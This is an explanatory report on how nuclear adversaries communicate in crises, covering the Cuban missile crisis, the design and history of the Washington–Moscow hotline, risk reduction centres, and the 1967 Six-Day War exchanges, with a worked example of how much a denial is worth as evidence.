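# Crisis communication between nuclear adversaries and the use of delay for clarification and attribution

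## Why adversaries misread each other and why minutes matter

Crisis communication between nuclear adversaries is the exchange of messages between governments that aim nuclear weapons at each other, when one of them may believe that an attack has begun or is coming. The messages can go through embassies, a third government that both sides trust, or a direct line, which is any standing communication link between the two governments or their militaries. A direct line between heads of state or government is called a hotline. Governments set up direct lines mainly to keep either side from mistaking an accident, a false alarm or a third party's act for an attack by the other. Deliberate delay serves the same purpose. A government arranges its forces and procedures so that its leader can wait for an explanation before deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

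The classic case is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which began when American reconnaissance found Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Some of President John F. Kennedy's advisers, including all the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted an air strike followed by an invasion. Kennedy instead ordered a naval "quarantine" of the island on 22 October, as the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis* recounts. For the next six days, he and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, bargained by means that nobody had designed for crisis negotiations.

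### Twelve hours for one letter

At 4:43 p.m. Moscow time on Friday 26 October, a messenger brought the US embassy a long letter from Khrushchev to Kennedy. It proposed, in loose terms, a way out in which Soviet ships would carry no arms to Cuba and the United States would promise not to invade. The island would then no longer need Soviet military specialists.

Embassy staff translated the letter, marked their telegram 7 p.m., and sent it in sections. According to notes in the State Department's document collection *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, the first section reached Washington at 6 p.m. local time and the last at 9 p.m., about twelve hours after the messenger's visit. At least one sentence arrived garbled. The original followed by air. Ambassador Foy Kohler later recalled a week of translating, encoding and dispatching a dozen major messages this way. According to Mullins (2013),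 in *Embassy Moscow*, Kohler and his staff had heard nothing of the crisis until 21 October, five days after it began in the White House.

When Kennedy's crisis committee, known as ExComm, met at 10 a.m. on the 26th, Khrushchev's letter was already in the Moscow embassy. The members didn't know about it and discussed a petroleum embargo as the next way to raise the pressure. The same day Kennedy told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he had heard hints of a Soviet withdrawal in return for a guarantee of Cuba's territory, but not enough to go on. He said he would face hard decisions if the talks produced nothing within 48 hours. The letter on its way to him, signed by Khrushchev, proposed much the same exchange.

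On Saturday Khrushchev used a faster route for his next letter, which Moscow radio broadcast at 5 p.m. local time, just as the Russian text reached the embassy. Kennedy soon read a news agency's summary aloud to ExComm. Khrushchev now also wanted American missiles out of Turkey. On the tapes in the JFK Library's podcast episode *Black Saturday*, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara asks how anyone can negotiate with a man who changes his deal before getting a reply.

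ExComm had two letters and no quick way to ask which one counted. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, reported an informal consensus that Friday's letter was Khrushchev's own and that "hard-nosed people" had overruled him on Saturday. The treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, suspected a stalling tactic. Kennedy thought the rapid succession of proposals gave cover for continued work on the missile sites.

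Bundy's theory was wrong. The historian Max Hastings says in the podcast that Khrushchev kept changing his own plans. Another historian, Serhii Plokhy, suggests that Khrushchev wrote on Friday fearing an imminent invasion, found on Saturday that none had come, concluded that the Americans had lost their nerve, and demanded more. Even the idea of a trade may have come from an American newspaper. The Soviet deputy premier Anastas Mikoyan told the Cubans in November that Moscow had not thought of the bases in Turkey until the columnist Walter Lippmann raised them on 25 October. Raymond Garthoff, who reports this in the Cold War International History Project's bulletin, cautions that not everything said in those talks was accurate.

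A faster link would probably have prevented some of the confusion. If Khrushchev's Friday letter had arrived by noon, Kennedy could have answered before Khrushchev went to bed, and on Plokhy's account it mattered a good deal what Khrushchev woke up to. But even with a faster link, ExComm would not have known why Khrushchev had changed his terms. Someone would still have had to ask him and then decide whether to believe his answer.

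### Ways round the embassies

Radio was quick, but it made messages public. Kennedy complained that once the Turkish proposal was public he could no longer talk privately to the Turks about missiles he considered obsolete. Yet that evening his staff gave his own reply to the press and the Soviet embassy in Washington while also cabling it to Moscow. On Sunday 28 October Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's terms over the radio. Dobrynin (1962), the Soviet ambassador in Washington, reported that his own instructions arrived an hour and a half after the broadcast because of a delay at the telegraph station. In the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), Kennedy explained that he was answering the broadcast at once, although the official text had not reached him.

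Private go-betweens raised a different problem, since it could be unclear whom they spoke for. On the 26th John Scali, a reporter for ABC News, had lunch with Aleksandr Feklisov, the head of the KGB's Washington station. Scali then took a three-part formula to the State Department. The Soviet Union would dismantle its bases under UN supervision, Fidel Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would pledge not to invade Cuba. Secretary of State Dean Rusk took this for the first concrete Soviet offer, and the administration used it to interpret Khrushchev's vaguer letter.

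*Using KGB Documents*, by Fursenko and Naftali, presents strong evidence from KGB files that the Soviet government did not initiate the proposal, contrary to Rusk's reading. Scali and Feklisov each reported at the time that the other man had brought it up. Feklisov's cable reached Moscow at 2:20 p.m. on the 27th, nearly a day after Khrushchev had sent his first letter. KGB staff took the usual hour to decipher and summarise it. It then lay in their chairman's office for four more hours, and by the time the Foreign Ministry had a copy, Khrushchev's second letter had gone out. By luck, the formula was close to one that both leaders could accept, so the mistake seems to have done no harm and may even have helped.

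The final bargain went through Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother. The Kennedys no longer had any use for an earlier go-between, the Soviet official Georgi Bolshakov, because they had concluded that Moscow had used him to pass on false assurances that it would send no offensive weapons to Cuba, according to an editors' note to a November cable by Dobrynin (1962). On the night of 27 October, Robert Kennedy instead went to Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, and secretly promised to remove the missiles from Turkey. He said that taking time to find a way out was "very risky", according to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*. In another translation of the same cable, *Dobrynin's Conversation with Robert F. Kennedy*, he also gives the ambassador the number of a direct telephone line to the White House, which was about the closest the two governments came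 to a hotline during the crisis.

### Three things to get wrong

A government in a crisis can be wrong about three separate things: whether an attack is happening, who is responsible for an act, and what the adversary intends. All three kinds of error occurred on Saturday 27 October.

An American U-2 spy plane on a routine flight towards the North Pole strayed over the Soviet Union because of a navigational error. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to escort it home. No attack was under way, but Soviet officers had only the track of an unexplained aircraft to go by. Hastings says that Kennedy was appalled because the Soviets could have taken the flight for reconnaissance ahead of a bomber raid. At sea, US ships were dropping small practice charges to make Soviet submarines surface, and no American knew that the submarines carried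 nuclear torpedoes. The Soviet captains knew of the method, but inside the hull they had trouble telling practice charges from real ones.

Over Cuba, a missile brought down another U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Castro had ordered his gunners to fire on American planes, and Cuban guns had been shooting at low-flying aircraft that day, but the missile was Soviet. It was unclear whether Moscow, Castro, or an officer on the spot had ordered the shot. Attribution means establishing who carried out an act and whether it was deliberate. Khrushchev's letter of the same day shows how little a general assurance can settle. He had written that the weapons worrying Kennedy were in the hands of Soviet officers, and he said this ruled out any accidental use. He was referring to the nuclear missiles, but the weapon that killed Anderson was also Soviet.

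ExComm members first reacted without enough evidence. "They've fired the first shot," said Paul Nitze, a defence official. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted to bomb the missile site the next day, and McNamara called invasion almost inevitable. Kennedy held off. His adviser Ted Sorensen recalled in 2002 that the president had wanted to "make certain who authorized that shot". According to the State Department's summary of the meeting, Kennedy gave somewhat different reasons, saying he would decide after learning whether the firing continued and what the Russians had replied through the United Nations. The written summary deserves more weight than a memory forty years old. In both accounts, he put off the reprisal because he expected to know more by the next day.

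Both sides badly misjudged each other's intentions. Khrushchev had told his colleagues days earlier that the missiles would almost certainly have to come out, Hastings says, but he kept blustering in public and nobody in Washington knew. A signal is a word or action meant to change what an adversary believes about one's intentions, and Khrushchev's signals suggested he would keep the missiles even as he was moving toward removing them. Governments also see signals where none were intended. A lost pilot can look like the scout for an air raid, and a columnist's suggestion may have looked to Moscow like a deal the White House would accept.

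Each kind of mistake takes different evidence to correct. Better radar can show that no bombers are coming, but it cannot show who gave an order to fire, let alone what Khrushchev would settle for. One mistake can also lead to another, because a government that already expects an invasion is more likely to see a stray aircraft as part of it. American officials drew the same lesson within weeks. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, describes a US working paper of December 1962 on the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. In it, officials warned that "erroneous assessments" in a crisis could bring a rapid and disproportionate response. They proposed an emergency link between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to in June 1963.

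### From days to minutes

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, leaders had days to act. The Joint Chiefs wanted the air strike on Monday the 29th and the invasion a week later, so a letter that took twelve hours used up much, but not all, of the available time. Leaders would have far less time after a warning that missiles were already in the air.

Early warning comes from satellites and radars that detect a possible missile attack and from analysts who assess the sensor data, now with growing help from AI. The warning reaches a leader through nuclear command and control, which is the people, procedures and communications by which leaders receive warning and order or withhold nuclear use. A leader who fears that the incoming missiles will destroy his own, or cut him off from his forces, may consider launch on warning, which means firing after his side has detected an attack but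 before it lands. He would be relying on sensor data alone, with no explosion to confirm the attack, and Cold War warning systems produced false alarms.

Decision time is the period between an assessed warning and the last moment at which a leader can still use a given option. A missile fired from one continent to another takes about half an hour to arrive, less than a twentieth of the time Khrushchev's letter took. One fired from a submarine near the coast, or from a neighbouring country, may take ten minutes or less. Detection and assessment take up the beginning of that period and the transmission of orders takes up the end, so the leader has only minutes to decide.

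There are two obvious remedies, a channel that can carry a clarification and a delay long enough for the clarification to arrive. They are linked by simple arithmetic. Suppose a leader asks the adversary what is going on. The time to an answer is

$$T = t_{\text{ask}} + t_{\text{find out}} + t_{\text{answer}} + t_{\text{assess}}$$

where the terms are the time to write and send the question, the time the other government needs to discover what its own forces have done, the time to compose and return a reply, and the time to translate that reply and judge whether to believe it. The answer can affect the decision only if $T$ is shorter than the decision time. A hotline cuts the sending time to almost nothing and does little for the rest. Feklisov's cable spent five hours inside KGB headquarters after it had arrived. If the other side needs twenty minutes to learn which unit fired, a leader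 with ten minutes gets nothing from a perfect line except, perhaps, a denial, which an attacker would send as well.

Delay helps little without a channel for communication. The leader who waits collects more of the same sensor data while his adversary wonders what the silence means. In Plokhy's account, roughly this happened overnight between the two letters. Kennedy had not attacked, and Khrushchev, with no message explaining why, mistook Kennedy's restraint for weakness. Waiting also gave the Soviets time to prepare. Kennedy reckoned that one more exchange over Turkey would take twenty-four hours, during which Soviet crews would make more missiles ready to fire. He could put off the reprisal for Anderson's death because messages were already moving through the UN, and soon would through his brother, and one of them might bring an answer before Monday.

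Miller points out that a hotline carries threats as easily as reassurance, and that quick, clear messages can do harm when haste is the danger or when a leader needs some ambiguity to back down without humiliation. The 1962 settlement needed some such ambiguity. Kennedy publicly accepted the terms of Friday's letter, while his brother privately conceded what Khrushchev had asked for on Saturday.

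## Setting up a direct line

American officials proposed an emergency link in December 1962. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, which according to Miller surprised Washington, and the two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) in Geneva on 20 June. The link was working by the end of August. The memorandum's main text is three short paragraphs, and nearly all the practical decisions are in the annex. Anyone who sets up a direct line today has to make much the same decisions: who sits at each end, whether they write or speak, which routes and language they use, how often they test the equipment, and what they may use the line for.

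### Whom to connect

The 1963 memorandum set up a direct link between heads of government. Only they can order or forbid nuclear use, and a message from one of them removes the doubt about authority that remained when Scali and Feklisov talked in 1962. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (Koop, 2012) describes a 1985 presidential directive that protects this authority on the American side. Operators may send a hotline message only with the president's explicit approval, and two people must take part in releasing it.

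Some officials disliked the idea for the same reason. When the magazine editor Jess Gorkin campaigned for a line in 1960, soldiers and diplomats reportedly objected to a president talking to the Russians behind their backs. They were protecting their own position, but their objection was also reasonable. Miller notes that a leaders' line can temporarily cut most of the government and the military out of the flow of information. Leaders also know little firsthand about what a particular ship or aircraft has just done.

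Officers near the incident know more, which is the argument for a deconfliction line, a direct line between military commands operating close to each other. These lines can be very simple. According to Koop's *Bilateral Hotlines Worldwide* (2012, updated February 2026), American and Russian forces in Syria used an unsecured telephone and a Google e-mail account from 2015. The line they set up in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, was basically an exchange of phone numbers between the US European Command in Stuttgart and the defence ministry in Moscow. A deconfliction line can help the other side find out sooner what happened. But a duty officer can usually speak only for his own command, and he can't promise what his government will do next.

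Mid-level lines connect ministers or security advisers. In 1999 the United States and Russia agreed on one between the American national security adviser and the secretary of Russia's Security Council. Miller sees the lower-level lines as a way to stop incidents from growing into crises and as a supplement to the leaders' line. That seems right, since a government may need to know both which unit fired and whether the other leader intends to continue.

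The memorandum requires each government to get messages promptly from its terminal to its leader, but lets it choose how. When Moscow sent its first message in June 1967, McNamara discovered that the American terminal was in the Pentagon, not in the White House as he had assumed. He ordered a quick patch to the White House, which later got its own terminal. Most people thought the Soviet terminal was in the Kremlin, but Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, once told American journalists that it was across Red Square in the Communist Party's headquarters.

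### Text or voice

The first hotline used teleprinters, which print at one end a message typed at the other, not the red telephone shown in films. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that leaders speaking by telephone would have depended too much on rapid translation, while printed messages gave them time to read carefully before responding. Koop adds that a telephone call forces leaders to give some sort of answer on the spot, which they may regret.

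Secrecy mattered too. The historian Bernd Greiner says in DW's *Ukraine war* that a teleprinter, unlike a telephone, couldn't be tapped. This isn't quite right, because an eavesdropper can tap any cable. The encryption made tapping useless. A machine at each end combined the message with a tape of random characters:

$$c_i = m_i \oplus k_i, \qquad m_i = c_i \oplus k_i$$

Here $m_i$ is a bit of the message, $k_i$ is the matching bit of the random tape and $c_i$ is the transmitted bit. The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same, so applying the same tape to $c$ recovers the message. If the tape is truly random and nobody reuses it for another message, someone who copies $c$ learns only the message's length.

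This encryption suited two governments that did not trust each other. Its security depended on the tape, so they could use a Norwegian machine that anyone could buy for about $1,000, and neither had to show the other a secret cipher. No comparably strong method existed for speech in the 1960s. The drawback was that couriers had to keep bringing new tapes. Each government made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other capital, so a break in diplomatic relations could eventually have left the hotline without tapes.

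Text was also slow to send. The teleprinters managed 66 words a minute, so Khrushchev's Friday letter of about 3,000 words would have taken some 45 minutes to transmit. That is far better than twelve hours, but longer than the flight of an intercontinental missile. President Ronald Reagan proposed adding fax in May 1983, and the two governments signed the *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet* (U.S. Department of State, 1984) on 17 July 1984. Fax was faster and could carry pictures. Reagan said in his announcement that maps or pictures could play a crucial role in resolving some misunderstandings (Reagan Library, 1984). For example, it is easier to show a fleet's course on a map than to describe it in words. The fax link went into service in 1986, and the operators switched off the teleprinters in 1988. Since January 2008 they have sent messages almost instantly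 by e-mail over a dedicated network.

In 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed on a separate secure telephone line between the two presidents' offices, mainly for routine calls that staff schedule in advance so that interpreters can be present. A caller can ask at once what a phrase means instead of waiting for another exchange of written messages. Most later lines between other countries are also telephone lines. Speech can now be encrypted, but the risk of hurried interpretation is as good an argument for text as it was in 1963.

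### Routes and backups

The first messages travelled from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, over a cable route that Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) puts at about 10,000 miles. Operators coordinated their work over a radio circuit through Tangier, which doubled as the backup. They needed the backup because a Danish bulldozer operator cut the cable near Copenhagen and a Finnish farmer ploughed it up. IEEE-USA InSight credits the radio circuit and frequent testing with preventing any harm.

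The two governments divided the cost of the circuits so that neither paid the other. The Soviet Union leased the stretch from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States leased the one from Washington to London, and they split the cost of the rest equally.

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to move the main traffic to satellites. Under the *Annex to the Agreement*, the United States provided one circuit through Intelsat, an international commercial system, and the Soviet Union provided another through its own Molniya II satellites. Each circuit had an earth station in both countries, so a failure in one satellite system left the other working. Each country could also have several terminals, with only one connected at a time, which allowed communication to continue if one building was lost.

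The change took more than six years. Soviet engineers worried about winter weather near Moscow, so they built a second Intelsat station near Lvov. The Molniya satellites did not stay over one spot, so the American station at Fort Detrick in Maryland had to switch the signal from one to the next every four hours. Both circuits became operational in January 1978. The two sides then closed the radio circuit but kept the cable as a backup, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Today's computer link also has two satellite routes and a cable, which is now fibre-optic. Koop gives the availability of the Fort Detrick station as better than 99.97 per cent, or less than three hours of outage a year. That figure applies to peacetime, and the hotline was not designed to survive a nuclear exchange.

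### Whose language, and how often to test

Washington writes in English and Moscow in Russian, and the receiving side translates. To make this possible, the governments exchanged teleprinters in 1963, sending four with Latin keyboards to Moscow and four with Cyrillic keyboards to Washington. Each leader's own wording reaches the other capital, so the two sides can check the original if they later disagree about its meaning. The receiving side bears the risk of a bad translation, but it also chooses the translator.

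A direct line needs skilled staff at all hours. In the Pentagon, an officer called the presidential translator leads each shift and reads an incoming message straight through to judge its urgency. If it can't wait, he translates it aloud to the president over a secure telephone. Otherwise he sends the White House a rough written translation, followed by a final version prepared with State Department translators. When a real message comes in, the staff lock the room's doors and answer directly to the president until they have dealt with it.

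The operators also test the line every hour. Washington transmits on the even hours and Moscow on the odd ones, so each side can notice a break within about two hours. The first American test, on 30 August 1963, was the typists' sentence about the quick brown fox, and the Soviet operators answered with a poetic description of the sun setting over Moscow. Both sides have since sent poems, short stories and passages about nature or music. These texts are too harmless to start a quarrel, and they give the translators practice in more than military vocabulary.

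South Korea and China set up lines between their navies and air forces in 2008 but reportedly never used them to rehearse a crisis. Even regular testing shows only that the equipment works. A corporal at each end tests the telephone between NATO's supreme commander in Europe and the chief of Russia's general staff every day, according to Koop, but in 2025 the Russian general no longer responded to his counterpart's calls.

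### What the line is for

The memorandum's only condition is that the link is "for use in time of emergency". The American proposal of December 1962 gave the example of a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation, and argued against listing every case in advance. A strict list might have made a leader hesitate in an unforeseen situation.

Reserving a line for emergencies makes any message on it alarming, which is partly the purpose, because staff will wake a president for it. Soviet officials thought it improper when President Jimmy Carter used the hotline for a personal message to Brezhnev. But governments also have routine information to exchange that can prevent an emergency, such as the date of the next missile test. In a September 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the American and Soviet governments planned to send such notices over the hotline. They later created a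 separate office to handle these notices.

### Risk reduction centres

A risk reduction centre is an office that exchanges routine notifications with its counterpart in the other country. In September 1987 the American secretary of state and the Soviet foreign minister agreed to set up one in each country. The centres opened on 1 April 1988, according to Crypto Museum's *Hotlines*, and have been staffed round the clock since. The American centre is in the State Department, and the Russian one is now in the defence ministry. After the Soviet Union broke up, the American centre also gained links to Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and in 2013 Washington and Moscow added messages about cyber incidents.

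Launch notifications are the notices most directly relevant to false alarms. Under an agreement of May 1988, each side tells the other at least 24 hours before it launches an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, and gives the planned date, launch area and impact area. When satellites detect a launch, analysts can check whether it matches one that was announced. This works only if the notice reaches the people watching the screens. In 1995, a Norwegian notice about a research rocket did not reach the Russian radar crews.

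Much of the centres' other traffic came from arms control treaties, above all New START, which took effect in 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. *After New START* (2026) argues that the treaty's inspections and notifications mattered as much as the caps because they reduced uncertainty about routine military movements. The two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023, or about six a day. An American analyst who saw that a mobile launcher had left its base could check whether Russia had reported the move.

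New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump had turned down a Russian offer to respect the treaty's central limits for another year. RFE/RL's *New START* reports that a senior State Department official denied that any informal agreement had replaced those limits. The expiry ended the legal duty to send treaty notices and data, but it probably had a limited effect on daily traffic because most of the notices had already stopped in 2023, when Russia suspended its participation and the United States withheld its own notices in response.

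Launch notifications continue because they are covered by a separate 1988 agreement. In August 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said it still sends them to the United States on a mutual basis, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). The centres can still explain a test launch, but they no longer provide regular updates on where the other side's missiles and bombers are.

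The ministry was responding to a call by the United States and 40 other countries for at least 24 hours' notice of all long-range ballistic missile and space launches. The signatories wanted each notice to give the class of missile, the planned time, the launch area and the direction of flight. They complained that recent tests in the Pacific had come without enough warning, according to Popov's *США и еще 40 стран потребовали предупреждать о запусках ракет за сутки* (2026). Moscow said the appeal was meant for countries that have no notification agreement. Sputnik's *美国及另外40国呼吁对发射弹道导弹进行提前通报* (2026) lists only three nuclear-armed states among the signatories: the United States, Britain and France.

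In 2000, Washington and Moscow agreed to go further and set up a joint centre to share early-warning data on launches as they happened. They don't appear to have opened it.

### Existing lines and missing ones

Koop's survey and Walker and Facini's *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (2022) are useful public inventories of the lines between nuclear-armed states. Both depend on what governments choose to reveal, and published dates don't always agree. For example, Walker and Facini date the line between London and Moscow to 1996, although the two governments agreed on it in 1967.

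| Pair | Who is connected | Medium | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russia | Leaders (hotline) | Text, now e-mail | 1963 | Working |
| US–Russia | Leaders | Telephone | Agreed 1990 | Working, mostly scheduled calls |
| US–Russia | Risk reduction centres | Data link | 1988 | Working, with less traffic |
| US–Russia | Commands, for Syria | Telephone, e-mail | 2015 | Closed by 2022 |
| US–Russia | Commands, for Ukraine | Telephone | 2022 | Not public |
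| US–China | Leaders | Telephone | 1998 | Leaders talk, use of a dedicated line unclear |
| US–China | Defence ministries | Telephone, later video | 2008 | Open, calls sometimes unanswered |
| US–India | Leaders | Secure line | 2015 | Open, between partners |
| Russia–China | Leaders | Telephone | 1998 | No reported closure |
| Russia–China | Defence ministries | Telephone | 2008 | No reported closure |
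| Russia–France | Leaders | Teleprinter, then fax | 1966 | No reported closure |
| Russia–UK | Leaders | Teleprinter, apparently upgraded 2011 | 1967 | No reported closure |
| India–Pakistan | Heads of military operations | Telephone | 1971 | Working |
| India–Pakistan | Prime ministers | Telephone | Disputed | Unclear |
| India–Pakistan | Foreign ministries | Telephone | 2004 | Apparently disused |
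| India–China | Leaders | Telephone | Agreed 2010 | Sources differ on whether it opened |
| India–China | Border commanders | Telephone | Several dates | Six lines reported in 2021 |
| Israel–Russia | Commands, for Syria | Telephone | 2015 | Effectively silent by 2022 |

The United States and China are trying to add to their direct lines. In September 2026 their militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), and their governments agreed on a channel for incidents involving AI, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The military memorandum was still under negotiation in mid-November because of disagreements within the American administration, according to Tserkovny's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), which cites the South China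 Morning Post. A few days later Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised to talk about nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Several pairs of nuclear states have no publicly known line. Britain and France have none with China. The United States has none with Pakistan, although American presidents have repeatedly had to help calm crises between Pakistan and India. Miller thinks a Washington–Islamabad line would be worth having. India and Pakistan have lines between their soldiers and between their diplomats, but none between the authorities that control their nuclear weapons.

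The most worrying gap is probably between the United States and North Korea. The American-led UN Command has a telephone line to the North Korean army at the border village of Panmunjom, but no known hotline connects the two countries' leaders. In 2018 Trump said he had given Kim Jong Un a direct number to call. Miller describes this as a sort of private hotline that lacks the protections of a formal one and is unlikely to be reliable in a crisis.

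## Using a line to correct a misreading

A message meant to correct a misreading has to tell the receiver what happened, what did not happen and what the sender is doing now. It also needs a fact that the receiver can check independently, because otherwise the receiver has only the word of a government it already suspects. If a crew fires a missile by accident, for example, a useful message would give the time and place of the launch and the missile's heading. It would state that no other missile has been launched and that crews are disconnecting the rest of the battery. It would also point to something the receiver's own radars or satellites can confirm, such as bombers still parked at a named airfield.

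### What a denial is worth

After an accident, a government will want to say at once that it did not mean to attack. A government that did mean to attack has good reason to say the same, because a few minutes of doubt may delay retaliation. So the denial alone is weak evidence. Its strength depends on how much more often innocent governments send it than guilty ones do.

The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Write $D$ for a deliberate attack, $A$ for an accident and $m$ for the message. Then

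$$\frac{P(D \mid m)}{P(A \mid m)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(m \mid D)}{P(m \mid A)}$$

The left side is the odds of a deliberate attack after the message has arrived. The right side is the odds before it arrived, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A message with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the receiver's opinion, while one with a ratio far below 1 reassures him.

In an example with invented numbers, a missile has landed, and the receiver thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it was a deliberate attack and an 80 per cent chance that it was an accident, so the odds of an attack are 0.25. He thinks a government would send a bare denial 95 per cent of the time after an accident and 90 per cent of the time after an attack. The ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so a bare denial barely changes the odds. Now suppose the denial includes a fact that he checks and finds true. He would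 expect such a message 80 per cent of the time after an accident but only 10 per cent of the time after an attack, because an attacker would usually have no such fact to offer.

| What the receiver gets | After an accident | After an attack | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an attack, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare denial | 95% | 90% | 0.95 | 19% |
| No denial | 5% | 10% | 2 | 33% |
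| Denial with a fact that checks out | 80% | 10% | 0.125 | 3% |
| No denial with such a fact | 20% | 90% | 4.5 | 53% |

Silence is informative too. A receiver who expects at least a denial and hears nothing raises his estimate of the probability of an attack from 20 to 33 per cent. If he expects a checkable fact and none comes, he will think an attack more likely than not. He would be misjudging a government that is still telephoning its own bases to find out what went wrong. That government should probably send what it knows at once, admit what it does not know, and say when it will write again.

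The 3 per cent figure depends on the 10 per cent estimate. An attacker can push the ratio back towards 1 by preparing a convincing false fact in advance, or by offering a true one that proves nothing, such as that its bombers are parked when the attack is coming by submarine. A leader who initially puts the chance of an attack at 60 per cent would also still put it at 16 per cent after the same reassuring message, which may be too high for someone who fears losing his forces in the next ten minutes.

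### The carriers and the *Liberty*

The hotline's first real test was the Six-Day War of June 1967, in which Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Washington backed Israel, Moscow armed Egypt and Syria, and both had warships in the Mediterranean. Twenty messages crossed the line between 5 and 10 June, nearly all between President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017), the most detailed study, counts 11 known episodes of hotline use during the Cold War. The 1967 episode is the only one whose messages scholars can easily read.

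The exchange began with a small misunderstanding. American operators asked their Soviet counterparts how to address Kosygin and, following the reply, addressed Johnson's first message to "Comrade Kosygin". Anatoly Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, later said the Russians wondered whether the president was making fun of them. Llewellyn Thompson, then the American ambassador to Moscow, told the story in 1968 in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

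On 6 June Egypt accused American carrier aircraft of joining the attacks on it. Johnson denied this to Kosygin and asked him to correct Cairo, "since you know where our carriers are". Soviet ships had been shadowing the carriers since 2 June. According to a note to the U.S. State Department's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, they could confirm that the carriers had stayed at least 200 miles from Egypt, Syria and Israel. Johnson's message took 22 minutes to get from the American terminal to the Soviet one. Simon and Simon report that the Soviet government then asked its ships' crews whether American planes had taken part. The crews answered no, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media.

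This comes close to the checkable denial in the invented example, except that Kosygin apparently never believed the Egyptian charge. Johnson's message therefore affected Soviet newspaper coverage more than Kosygin's own view. Kosygin could have spared the Americans further effort with one sentence telling Johnson what the ships had reported, but he didn't send one. The Americans went on rebutting the charge through their embassy and at the UN, and on 7 June Johnson complained about it again over the hotline, writing that it had by then led to mob attacks on American embassies and a break in relations with seven Arab countries.

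The best-known use came two days later, on 8 June, after Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. The news reached the Pentagon at 9:11 a.m. Washington time, and the Sixth Fleet ordered armed planes from two carriers to defend the ship. Nobody in Washington yet knew who the attackers were. Soviet observers were about to see American warplanes heading towards Egypt, just after Egypt had alleged that American planes had bombed it.

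The documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* give the times. At 10:15 Foy Kohler, by now a senior State Department official, telephoned the Soviet embassy to explain the flight. Half an hour later word arrived from Tel Aviv that Israel had hit the ship by mistake. Johnson approved a hotline message at 11:00, and the Soviet terminal received it at 11:24. He told Kosygin about the torpedoing and the planes, said the planes' "sole purpose" was to investigate, and asked him to inform the proper parties. Kosygin replied at 12:20 that he had passed the message to President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt. Johnson received a translation ten minutes later.

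The exchange ended an hour and a half after Johnson gave his approval. Kohler's telephone call came an hour before the hotline message, yet Simon and Simon find that Kosygin first learned of the attack from the hotline. The embassy still had to get the news to Moscow, while the hotline ended a short walk from the Soviet leaders. Thompson thought this was a very successful use of the line and said it had made a big impression on the Russians.

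The message was less accurate than its reputation suggests. The fleet's commander had authorised the pilots to use force "including destruction" to protect the *Liberty*, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Commander of the Sixth Fleet* (1967), which goes well beyond investigation. He had also ordered all the strike aircraft back at 10:40, more than half an hour before the hotline operators sent Johnson's explanation of why they were coming. No harm followed, since planes that turn round look even less like an attack. But if the pilots had found the torpedo boats and opened fire, Soviet observers would have seen them do what Johnson had just said they were not there to do, so a statement the other side can check helps only if the sender has made sure it is accurate.

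### An ultimatum and a calm reply

On 10 June, as Israeli forces advanced in Syria despite a ceasefire, Kosygin used the line to issue a threat. His message of 8:48 a.m. Washington time said that unless Israel stopped within a few hours, the Soviet Union would take necessary steps, "including military", and might clash with the United States. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military".

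Johnson's advisers worried that a polite answer would look like backing down, and they suspected that Moscow might be testing them. Johnson wrote calmly over the hotline to reassure Moscow that Israel was accepting the ceasefire, and he turned the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean as a warning. In Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, recalls pointing out that Soviet submarines would report the turn to Moscow immediately.

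The two leaders sent six messages in a little over three hours. Television pictures from the Security Council settled the matter by showing that Israel had told the UN's General Odd Bull it would accept his ceasefire arrangements. Johnson's staff put this into his next message. Kosygin confirmed that he had been in touch with Damascus, where the United States no longer had an embassy.

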